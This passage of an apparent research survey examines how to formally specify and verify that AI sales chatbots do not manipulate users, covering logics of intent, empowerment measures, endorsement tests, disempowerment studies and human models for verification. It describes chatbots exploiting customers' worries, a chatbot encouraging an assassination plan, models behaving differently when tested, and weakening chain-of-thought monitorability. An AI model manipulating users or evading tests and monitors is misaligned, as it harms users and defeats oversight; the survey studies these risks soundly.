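| Coercion | Eᵢᵈ(Eⱼᵈφ ∧ KⱼEᵢᵈEⱼᵈφ) | i deliberately gets j to do φ deliberately and makes sure j knows this |
| Persuasion | EᵢᵈBⱼφ | i deliberately gets j to believe φ |

One theorem is that whoever deliberately gets another person to do something has also done it. Leturc and Bonnet connect this with legal responsibility. The coercion formula is less convincing, because it contains nothing about pressure. In the e-book experiment, most people picked a sponsored title even when they knew about the promotion. Under the formula, if the chatbot deliberately brought this about and made sure people knew, it coerced them, which seems wrong.

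Leturc and Bonnet apply the logic to an online seller who builds up a customer's trust to make a sale. The customer can't distinguish this situation from one where the seller has no such plan, so the formula for manipulation is true. But they specified by hand what the seller deliberately brings about in each possible situation and which situations the customer can tell apart. For a real chatbot, those are the facts in dispute. A finding of no manipulation is even weaker, because it holds only relative to a finite set of statements that the agents can reason about, so a proof that the chatbot conceals nothing would cover only the concealments that somebody had thought to include.

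More recent work has the same gap. In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) track gradual changes of belief over a conversation, and count the conversation as successful manipulation if there is belief change, concealment and intent. They analyse a real exchange in which a chatbot encouraged a man who later went to prison for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Their framework classifies the chatbot's praise of his plan as a lie and the whole exchange as successful manipulation. But the transcript shows only what each side wrote, so Brännström and colleagues had to assign the beliefs, including the chatbot's disbelief in its own praise and the man's initial disbelief in his stated purpose.

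### Intent as an added clause

A specification could count an influence as manipulation only if the system intended it, which would exclude accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues summarize Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal definition of intent. Roughly, a system intended an action if it performed the action, it had an alternative, and no alternative had higher expected utility under the system's own utility function and world model.

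The specification also needs to distinguish the effects a system aimed at from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) proposes that a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance would make some other decision just as good. For example, the customer buys B 50% of the time after a message that worries her and 30% of the time after the leaflet. If she were going to be just as worried whatever the chatbot sent, the leaflet would sell B as well as the message does, so the chatbot intended the worry. If the message also bores her, guaranteeing her boredom would not make the leaflet sell any better, so the boredom is a side effect.

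The definitions require different access to the system. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires a tester to know the system's utility function and world model, which in a language model are at best implicit in the network. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which tries to read a network's internal workings, will help. A behavioural test requires less access. For example, the tester could tell the chatbot that a certain customer buys when she feels reassured and not when she feels worried. If the chatbot switches from alarming her to soothing her, it is probably choosing messages for their effect on sales. However, a chatbot may behave differently if it detects the test.

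Another definition of intent, from Ashton, requires among other things that the system can observe when the result occurs. A company could exploit this condition by training a chatbot on sales and then deploying it without telling it who bought what. The deployed chatbot could not observe the sales, so it would not count as intending them, even though its messages were the same as before.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can sometimes spot manipulation by reading it. If a chatbot writes that a customer misses her daughter and that it should therefore mention missed calls, the tester hardly needs a formal definition to recognise the manipulation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring such text for intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that this kind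 of monitoring may not remain possible.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. It calls these imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

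This research is about overseeing AI systems in general, but it also applies to sales chatbots, because a manipulative plan is no easier to read than any other. An author can sensibly count written evidence of intent to manipulate against a chatbot, but the absence of such evidence is only weak evidence that the chatbot has no such intent, and will probably become weaker.

### Covertness as an added clause

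Whether a system satisfies a clause about covertness depends on the user's state of mind, not the system's. Franklin and colleagues adopt a definition that lists three things a person may be unaware of: the attempt to influence her, how the influence works, and its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. Each needs its own check. A "sponsored" label discloses the attempt, but a customer who reads it may still not know that the chatbot has detected her worries, or that she would have chosen differently without its influence.

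Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes. The paired messages partly avoid these problems. If listing B first raises its share by 7 points, the tester can ask customers how much they think the order matters to people like them, rather than whether it influenced their own choice. If most answer "not at all", the effect is covert in the last of Franklin and colleagues' three senses.

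## Specifying that the user's autonomy is preserved

A specification can state what must remain true of the user after the system influences her, instead of forbidding kinds of influence. It might require that she still has the options she had before, or that she would accept the influence if she learned how it worked. Engineers have worked mostly on preserving options, because they can count them, although acceptance is closer to what philosophers mean by autonomy.

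### Counting options in bits

The usual measure of open options is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, starts from the thought that, other things being equal, it is better to keep one's options open. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied the measure to people whom an AI system assists. The empowerment of a person in state s is

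𝓔(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is her action, S′ is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose among her actions.

Suppose the phone company sells plans A and B, each with a monthly or a two-year contract, and each of the four contracts has a working button. The mutual information is highest when a customer is equally likely to press any of them, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose the chatbot steers 95% of customers to the two-year contract for B, and the rest divide evenly among the other three. All four buttons still work, so empowerment is still 2 bits. But the entropy of customers' actual choices, which measures how spread out they are, has fallen to

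−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ (0.05/3) ≈ 0.37 bits

If the company instead hid both monthly contracts, empowerment would fall to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A rule that keeps empowerment at 2 bits would therefore detect when the user's options are restricted, but not when the user is steered among them. This follows from the definition because the probabilities in the formula are used only to calculate empowerment, never to generate behaviour, as Du and colleagues note.

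The rule is easy to check, because a tester can count working buttons without any model of human cognition. But the rule's author has to decide what counts as an available action. If ordering a monthly contract by phone counts, the system can hide the button without reducing customers' available actions. Falsely telling customers that monthly contracts no longer exist doesn't reduce them either, as long as the buttons work. The rule would even allow every button to sell a different contract from the one on its label, because customers would still have their 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites a similar earlier observation that randomly rearranging the controls of an assistive interface leaves the information between commands and next states unchanged.

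### Assistants trained to empower people

Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without knowing her goal. In one simulation, blocks trapped a person in the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one was correct. It succeeded only 50% of the time when every space was a candidate, and 55% when its short list left out the true goal, because it sometimes put a block on the space she was trying to reach. The assistant trained to increase her empowerment always succeeded, but she took nearly twice as many steps as with ideal goal inference.

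They also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot. Adding a rough stand-in for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the landing rate from 17% to 33%. But participants didn't report feeling significantly more in control, and too much weight on empowerment made the copilot hover and prevent landing. A sales chatbot that maximized empowerment might similarly never let anyone sign a contract, since signing removes options. Requiring a minimum level of empowerment until the customer decides seems a better specification than maximizing it.

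Later work often replaces empowerment with "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the choices people actually make. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adopted it partly because it is easier to estimate. Across the phone company's customers, it would be 0.37 bits after the steering, so it reflects a change that ordinary empowerment misses. But it would also be 0.37 bits if 95% of customers had compared all four contracts and found the same one best, and it is zero for a single customer who knows exactly what she wants.

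In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They trained an assistant on the stretches of programs that another model could predict, so that it would complete the obvious part and stop where the programmer had a real choice. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one without this training whose suggestions were capped in length. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). All the tasks were competitive programming problems. In sales, customers' choices may be predictable because the customers were steered. If 95% of them already end up with the two-year contract for B, an assistant that completes the predictable part would fill in that contract for the next customer too.

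Empowering one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander had lower effective empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. A specification for a chatbot that sells family plans would therefore have to cover the autonomy of the other family members as well as the user's.

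### Power to reach one's own goals

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that a loss of empowerment doesn't show what people can still attain by their own lights. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does. For each goal g a person might have, let C_g be the probability that she would attain it if she had it, discounted for delay. Her power is then

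I = log₂ Σ C_g²

where the sum runs over all possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice.) If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k bits, which matches ordinary empowerment. But C_g takes account of her mistakes. An assistant that maximized ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one that maximized this measure would stop before the menu became confusing.

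The table compares the measures for the phone company. It leaves out delay and counts only the four contracts as possible goals. In the row about the confusing page, equal numbers of customers want each contract.

| What happens | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Power to reach goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers divide evenly among four contracts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% take one contract because the chatbot showed them it is the best deal | 2 | 0.37 | 2 |
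| 95% take it because the chatbot gave them a worry that makes them want it | 2 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 95% take it because the page is confusing, and those who want another contract get it one time in 15 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| The company removes two contracts, and customers divide evenly between the others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Users' power to reach their goals falls almost to zero when steering stops them from getting what they want, but not when steering changes what they want, because the formula takes goals as given. Calculating this power also requires a model of how people with each goal behave, so counting buttons is not enough.

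Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed the measure only in theory. They expect that a system maximizing it might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. A specification that uses this objective to protect autonomy would therefore still need a rule against deception.

### Would she endorse the influence?

None of the three measures distinguishes the well-informed customers from the worried ones. The two groups differ in how they came to want the contract, and philosophers have two main ways of including this in an account of autonomy.

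Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical account, from 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire that she rejects at the higher level. Gerald Dworkin also made autonomy depend on reflection about one's own desires, but he saw that someone else might have induced a person's approval of her desires, for instance by hypnosis. He therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that the person's reflection must be free of manipulation and deception.

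John Christman's account is historical. In the version he published in 1991, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of influences that impair it.

These accounts suggest a test that asks whether a person would endorse an influence on learning how it worked. Let d be the chatbot's message to customer u, and let k_d be a full explanation of how and why the chatbot chose it. Write E_u(d, k_d) = 1 if she would endorse the influence after receiving both. The specification requires

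E_u(d, k_d) = 1, for every customer u and every message d that the policy sends her

This is a counterfactual, because most customers never get the explanation. The man who lies awake worrying about losing touch with his daughter would probably object if he learned that the chatbot had recorded this worry and mentioned missed calls because mentioning them sells plan B to people like him. A customer probably wouldn't object if she learned that the chatbot had multiplied her data use by the price per gigabyte.

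The test concerns how the user was influenced, and people can judge that differently from the result. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most participants who had kept their book still kept it after the researchers explained the promotion. They may have liked the book but resented the sales pitch, or not cared enough to change their minds, so a tester has to ask about the influence separately.

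A harder problem is that the influence may have produced the endorsement. If a chatbot spent months convincing a customer that it understands her better than she understands herself, she might read the explanation and be grateful. Dworkin's condition would exclude her answer, but only because it requires that nobody manipulated her reflection. A specification meant to define manipulation can't rely on that requirement without being circular. Christman's wording is less circular, but the tester still needs a list of the influences that impair reflection.

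One way round this is to ask somebody the chatbot hasn't influenced. Let d₀ be the plain leaflet. E_u(d₀, k_d) is then the judgement the same customer would make if she had read only the leaflet and then learned what the chatbot would have done to her. A tester could estimate how often customers would object by randomly assigning some to read the leaflet and then explaining to them what the chatbot would have done. This removes the chatbot's effect on the judge, but not the effect of years of earlier advertising. It also lets people veto a change before they see the point of it, as the tired Diana would, who would rather not be told to exercise. Requiring endorsement from both versions of the customer protects better against manipulation, but it would forbid some good teaching and therapy.

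### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for losses of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The researchers count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for each of these:

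- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make or carry out decisions that depend on values, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

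A language model rated each from "none" to "severe". Severe ratings were most common for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The model's errors matter a good deal at rates this low. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Potential for disempowerment was more common when users were vulnerable or emotionally attached to the chatbot.

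The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them and said things like "it wasn't me". These users would fail the endorsement test. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them. This didn't test endorsement directly, because nobody had explained to these users how the influence worked, but it suggests how often users could endorse an influence that had distorted their beliefs.

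User ratings show the same pattern. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations with actual reality distortion also scored above average. Those with actual value judgement or action distortion, which testers recognize partly by expressions of regret, scored well below average. User satisfaction is therefore a poor check on autonomy, and training on it could make disempowerment more common. A standard preference model, which scores replies during training, did somewhat better than the raw ratings would suggest. Choosing the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering ones were.

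In the more than 500,000 rated conversations, which date from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common over time, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't determine why. A change of topics doesn't explain the rise, because it also appeared within the highest-risk topics. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide.

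The scheme's main weakness as a specification is that the potential it rates may not lead to harm. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult letter may be expressing her values well, and the researchers accept that deferring to others is often fine. The scheme also can't detect what the transcript doesn't reveal. It rates biased information as moderate reality distortion potential, which should cover a phone chatbot that mentions only the complaints about plan A. But a rater who had never heard of the complaints about plan B would have no reason to give the chatbot that rating.

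### Six behaviours that support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests only the chatbot's behaviour. It defines agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action, and uses theories of agency to derive six behaviours that should support it. Each behaviour is tested with 500 simulated user messages, and a language model grades each reply by deducting points from ten. The average scores cover 25 models.

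| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value that conflicts with, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
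| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A model that does well on one of these behaviours can do poorly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest of any developer's on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models don't always do better either. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. A single autonomy score would hide these differences. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the results as a leaderboard or a training target.

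The value manipulation test covers less than its name suggests. For example, a customer might write that she wants a plan whose price is a palindrome, even if it costs more. The chatbot passes if it helps her find one and fails if it pushes her towards a cheaper plan. The researchers chose such values to avoid political and moral disputes, but a sales chatbot could pass every test of this kind and still exploit customers' worries.

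Each test also assumes that a particular behaviour is good for the user's agency, but an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and some people want a chatbot as a companion. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, an individual's scores agreed only weakly with the other raters' average (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People evidently disagree about what supports agency, as they do about what counts as manipulation.

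Each test in the benchmark is a single message and reply, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests longer conversations and combines criteria from 26 benchmarks. Conversation length matters for autonomy because, in the Claude study, most conversations with reality distortion potential got worse as they went on.

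## Modelling the human: what can be checked without a validated model of cognition

A validated model of human cognition is one whose predictions have matched what similar people did in similar conversations. A tester does not need one to check rules about what a chatbot writes, what data it receives or what its training rewards. To check rules about what happens in a customer's mind, the tester needs either such a model or an experiment on people, and a few of these rules depend on facts that no experiment can supply.

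The table applies this to specifications for a phone company's chatbot.

| Specification | Facts about people it needs | Can a tester do without a model of cognition? |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements about the plans | None | Yes |
| Four working contract buttons until the customer decides | None | Yes |
| No incentive to change a belief or mood | Which states of mind messages can affect, and which of those affect revenue | Yes, if the diagram is right |
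| Sales of B at most 5 points above the leaflet's | What two randomly assigned groups choose | Yes, with an experiment |
| Order and tone make no difference to choices | What people choose after each version | Yes, with an experiment, for the features it varies |
| Beliefs close to an ideal reasoner's | What customers believe before and after the chat | Partly, by asking them |
| No hidden influence | What customers know about the influence and its effects | Partly, by asking them |
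| Customers would endorse the influence | How they would judge it after a full explanation | Partly, by explaining it to a sample |
| Path-specific objective | How worry would have developed after the leaflet, and what customers that worried would buy | No |
| Limited change in preferences | How preferences develop with and without the chatbot, and how they show in choices | No |
| Every possible self rates the policy at least as highly as inaction | What every self the customer could become would want | No |
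| Power to reach one's own goals | How people with each possible goal would behave | No |

The easiest specifications to check tend to be the furthest from what people mean by manipulation. For example, a chatbot can pass a check that it leaves all four buttons working and still frighten a customer into pressing one of them.

### Proofs about a modelled customer

When a specification concerns people, a verifier has to join the chatbot C to a human model H and prove something about the pair:

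C ∥ H ⊨ φ

The theorem states that the AI system C, running together with the user model H, satisfies the property φ. Suppose H describes customers who start with an accurate estimate of their monthly data use and never change it by more than 1 gigabyte per message. If the chatbot sends at most five messages about data, a verifier can prove that no customer's estimate ends up more than 5 gigabytes off. A real customer whose estimate jumps by 8 gigabytes after one alarming message doesn't refute the theorem, because it covers only customers who behave as H describes.

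Papers disagree about how much H has to include. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that validating a specification for an agent in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model to cover only the future effects relevant to the specification. That seems right, but it lets us leave less out of H for manipulation than for most other properties. The phone company can leave out its customers' eyesight, but little about their beliefs, moods and habits is clearly irrelevant to whether a message manipulates them.

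### How small errors add up

No model of a human will be exactly right, so the verifier needs to know how much an error in H can affect the result. The usual measure of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Suppose a customer can reply only "yes" or "no". If H gives "yes" a 30% chance and the true chance is 31%, the total variation is 0.01.

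Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved how such errors accumulate. If the model is wrong by at most ε at each step, it is wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ about anything that can happen within k steps. With an error of 0.01 per step and 50 steps, which a customer who gets one message a week reaches in about a year, this gives

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

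Adding the errors gives 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is also a valid bound but a looser one. Under the tighter bound, if a verifier proves that a customer modelled by H has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a false belief about her data use, the true chance could be as low as about 55%. Real errors may partly cancel, which would make the gap smaller. But the bound is tight, because a customer who has a 1% chance at every step of doing something that H rules out can reach it.

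To keep the total error below 0.05 over 50 steps, the error per step would have to stay below about 0.001. Estimating one yes-or-no response that precisely takes nearly a million observations, and the bound requires the same precision for every state a customer could be in. The phone company might have a million observations of ordinary customers, but not of customers who haven't slept, have just lost a job and have been talking to the chatbot for three hours.

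### The human models that verifiers have

Engineers verify systems that include people, mostly in aviation. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews models of pilots and other operators. Some parts of these models are precise. Fitts's law, for example, relates the time someone takes to point at a target to the target's distance and width. The models are much less precise about hidden states such as workload, trust, situational awareness, boredom, complacency and vigilance, many of which the survey describes as hard to define precisely or measure directly. Even workload, which researchers have studied extensively, has no commonly accepted formal definition, and different ways of measuring it often give conflicting results.

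Trust is the only item on that list that bears much on persuasion. Operator models are built to predict whether a bored or overloaded pilot will miss a warning or misunderstand what the autopilot is doing. Their designers can take the pilot's goals as given, because everyone involved wants the plane to land safely. A specification against manipulation needs a model of how a user's goals and beliefs change when a system chooses its messages to change them.

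A more general starting point is the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus outline of the mind's fixed parts, such as working memory, long-term memory and perception. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prepare three small cognitive models for nuXmv, a model checker (a program that searches all the states a system can reach for violations of a property). In the first, an agent eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty, and eats first when both. The second recalls sentences such as "A hippie is in the park", and takes longer when it has learned more facts about the same person or place. The third measures out water with two jugs.

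Despite the title, the researchers report that they did not carry out automated verification. They translated the models by hand into a form that nuXmv accepts, aiming to check whether each model completes its task and eventually stops. The translation left out random memory retrieval and learning. Earlier work that they review did automatically check cognitive models for defects such as deadlocks. But this kind of check shows that a program faithfully implements a psychological theory, and the theory could still be wrong about people. None of the three models covers flattery or fear, and a model of persuasion without learning would leave out most of the subject.

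### Predicting what a conversation does to a belief

One could ask a language model to predict how people will react instead of building a human model from theory. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this on 1,035 people, who each discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second rating.

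*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the changes four models predicted and people's actual changes, so the predictions accounted for roughly 14% to 21% of the variation. The models' root mean square error was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done about as well as the worst model and only slightly worse than the best.

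The models predicted the average change more accurately than they predicted each person's change. GPT-4o underestimated the mean change by 1.3 points and Llama 3.1 overestimated it by 2.8, which would be more than half of a 5-point tolerance. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores didn't reliably improve the predictions. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its messages to the person, and the researchers suggest that overt strategies are easier to predict. If so, such models will be least reliable at predicting the effects of subtle influence, which is what a specification most needs to catch.

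The four models are no longer recent, and nobody had trained them for this task, so better predictors probably exist or soon will. But accuracy on recorded conversations isn't enough, because if the phone company trains its chatbot to keep the predicted change small, training will favour messages whose effects the predictor underestimates.

### Two gaps that more data won't close

When an interaction has several steps, no experiment can measure the quantity that a path-specific objective needs. Suppose the chatbot's first message gets a customer to open a calculator that shows her past data use. The result may worry her and may also inform her choice. The objective scores the message as if her worry had developed as it would have after the leaflet, when she wouldn't have opened the calculator. But it lets everything else respond to the message, so she did open it. The score therefore describes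 a customer who both did and didn't open the calculator, and no random assignment can produce such a customer.

Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that covers such cases. An experiment can't identify the effect if some variable, here the calculator, lies on both a path that counts toward the effect and a path that doesn't. Further assumptions can make the effect identifiable, and a designer can build them into a simulated customer. But then the answer depends partly on the designer's assumptions about the mind, which the experiment can't test.

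The other gap concerns how many individual customers the chatbot switches. The phone company would get the same figures of 30% and 50% whether the chatbot switched 20% of customers from A to B and none back, or 50% to B and 30% back. So s, the share that the chatbot switches from A to B, could be anything from 20% to 50%, and even a trial with ten million customers would give the same range. If the specification forbids the chatbot to switch more than 25% of customers to B, these figures don't show whether it complies.

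Knowing more about each customer can narrow the range. Suppose half of the customers are light users and half are heavy users. Among light users, none choose B unaided and 30% do after the chat. Among heavy users, 60% choose B unaided and 70% do after the chat. The chatbot must then have switched exactly 30% of light users, because none of them would have chosen B anyway. For heavy users, the share is between 10% and 40%. Overall, s lies between 20% and 35%, and the limit is still inside that range. The company could assume that the chatbot never puts anyone off B, which gives exactly 20%, but this is an assumption about people, and some customers do react to a sales pitch by choosing the other product. An author can avoid the problem by limiting the change in the overall share, as long as readers don't mistake this for a limit on how many people the chatbot switches.

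### What undecidability rules out

Another, more sweeping argument is that nobody can verify AI systems at all. It rests on Rice's theorem, from 1953. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains that for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

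*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a general version of the proof. In the phone company example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given chatbot will ever send a false deadline. For any program P, we could build a chatbot that first runs P without sending any messages, then sends a false deadline once P finishes. Checking this chatbot would therefore show whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

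It is still possible to prove properties of a particular chatbot. For example, a chatbot that can only copy sentences from an approved list containing no deadlines will never send a false deadline. For this reason, Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties.

Deployed systems are also finite. If a network always halts and takes inputs of L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ of them. But for a message of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, the number of possible inputs has more than 2,400 digits, so trying them all would take far too much computation. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) likewise finds that, for a family of networks related to today's language models, deciding whether any input produces a certain output is impossible in general. It is possible when inputs have a maximum length, but can still take a very large amount of computation.

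*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a time limit makes every requirement checkable, but that a checker that is always correct must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. The paper also considers a requirement that doesn't involve people, that a program's output never depend on a secret. Without a time limit, no method can confirm every program that complies or every program that violates it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. Engineers already verify security software despite this undecidability, so it is no special objection to formalizing manipulation.

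Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes from a wider range of arguments that we can at best make AI safer, never perfectly safe, and that this isn't enough when human survival is at stake. It might well be enough for a phone chatbot, whose specification already includes a tolerance.

### When proofs are cheap

For decades, the practical obstacle to verification was the labour of writing proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Donaldson reports a sudden, large improvement with the leading AI models of late 2025, and used one to complete a sizeable proof without any previous experience of the proof language Lean. A conventional program checks every step and rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI.

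The checker can't detect a mistake in the specification, as Donaldson points out. Nor can it detect one in the human model, which the theorem takes as an assumption. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the specification and the human model become the harder parts to supply. AI can help to write specifications too, although *LiveFMBench* (2026) found that models and agents could still fail to produce correct ones for software even under best-effort conditions. They will probably improve, but better theorem proving won't produce evidence about how customers react, which has to come from customers.

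Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argue that physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely as formal systems, and that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies should run only versions that provably don't. They want AI to find the proofs while humans, with AI assistance, keep control of the specifications. They expect that the verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A company could follow this part of the proposal by replacing its language model with a simpler program.

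They offer little support for their claim about social systems, which is the one that matters for manipulation. Their worked-out examples are mostly about security, where it is fairly easy to write down the requirement that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. To counter armies of persuasive bots, they propose requiring proof that whoever posts is human. That can be checked, but it only restricts who may post and doesn't address how a post affects its readers.

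Critics have concentrated on the modelling. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete symbolic rules, and that even if they had them, a prover would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but welcomes verified software as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, accepted most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because he thinks AI systems are likely to become much more mathematically sophisticated. For manipulation, the critics' argument seems stronger, because a human model needs psychology, which has fewer exact laws than biology, and the starting conditions include what each customer is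 worried about that evening.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark has also proposed something weaker, a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, similar to the law on drugs. The comparison rather favours experiments, since drug companies get their numbers from trials on people rather than from a model of the body.

Recent funding has gone to problems with clearer specifications. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has since narrowed its applications to cybersecurity and broadened its work on general tools for mathematical assurance. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to any difficulty with modelling people. It also funds Donaldson's Keystone project, which aims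 to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. The specification for this software is unusually clear because a model's weights and the preceding text exactly determine its calculations. But a proof that the phone company's servers run its chatbot without error would not show whether the chatbot manipulates anyone.

### Properties that need no cognitive model

Four kinds of rule restrict the system's inputs, statements or training. They require no knowledge of how customers think, and the company could check all of them before the first customer logs in.

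A limit on data access can be exact. If w is a sensitive record, such as a note that a customer seems lonely, and x is everything else the chatbot receives, the rule is

π(d | x, w) = π(d | x, w′), for every message d and all x, w and w′

The rule requires that changing the note never changes the probability of any message. The simplest way to guarantee this is to never pass the note to the chatbot, which engineers can confirm by inspecting the software. But the chatbot may still learn that the customer is lonely, either because she mentions it or by inferring it from calls at three in the morning. The rule also doesn't prevent tactics that work on everybody, and it blocks helpful uses of the note along with harmful ones.

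A ban on false statements can be checked wherever there is a record to compare them with. A company selling mobile plans, for example, can store every price, deadline and data allowance in a database and block any message that contradicts it. This is easier than proving that a chatbot never lies, which would require knowing what the chatbot believes. The ban still allows a chatbot to mislead by selection, for example by mentioning only the complaints about one plan. The check also misses claims that no database covers, such as "you'll regret choosing the smaller plan".

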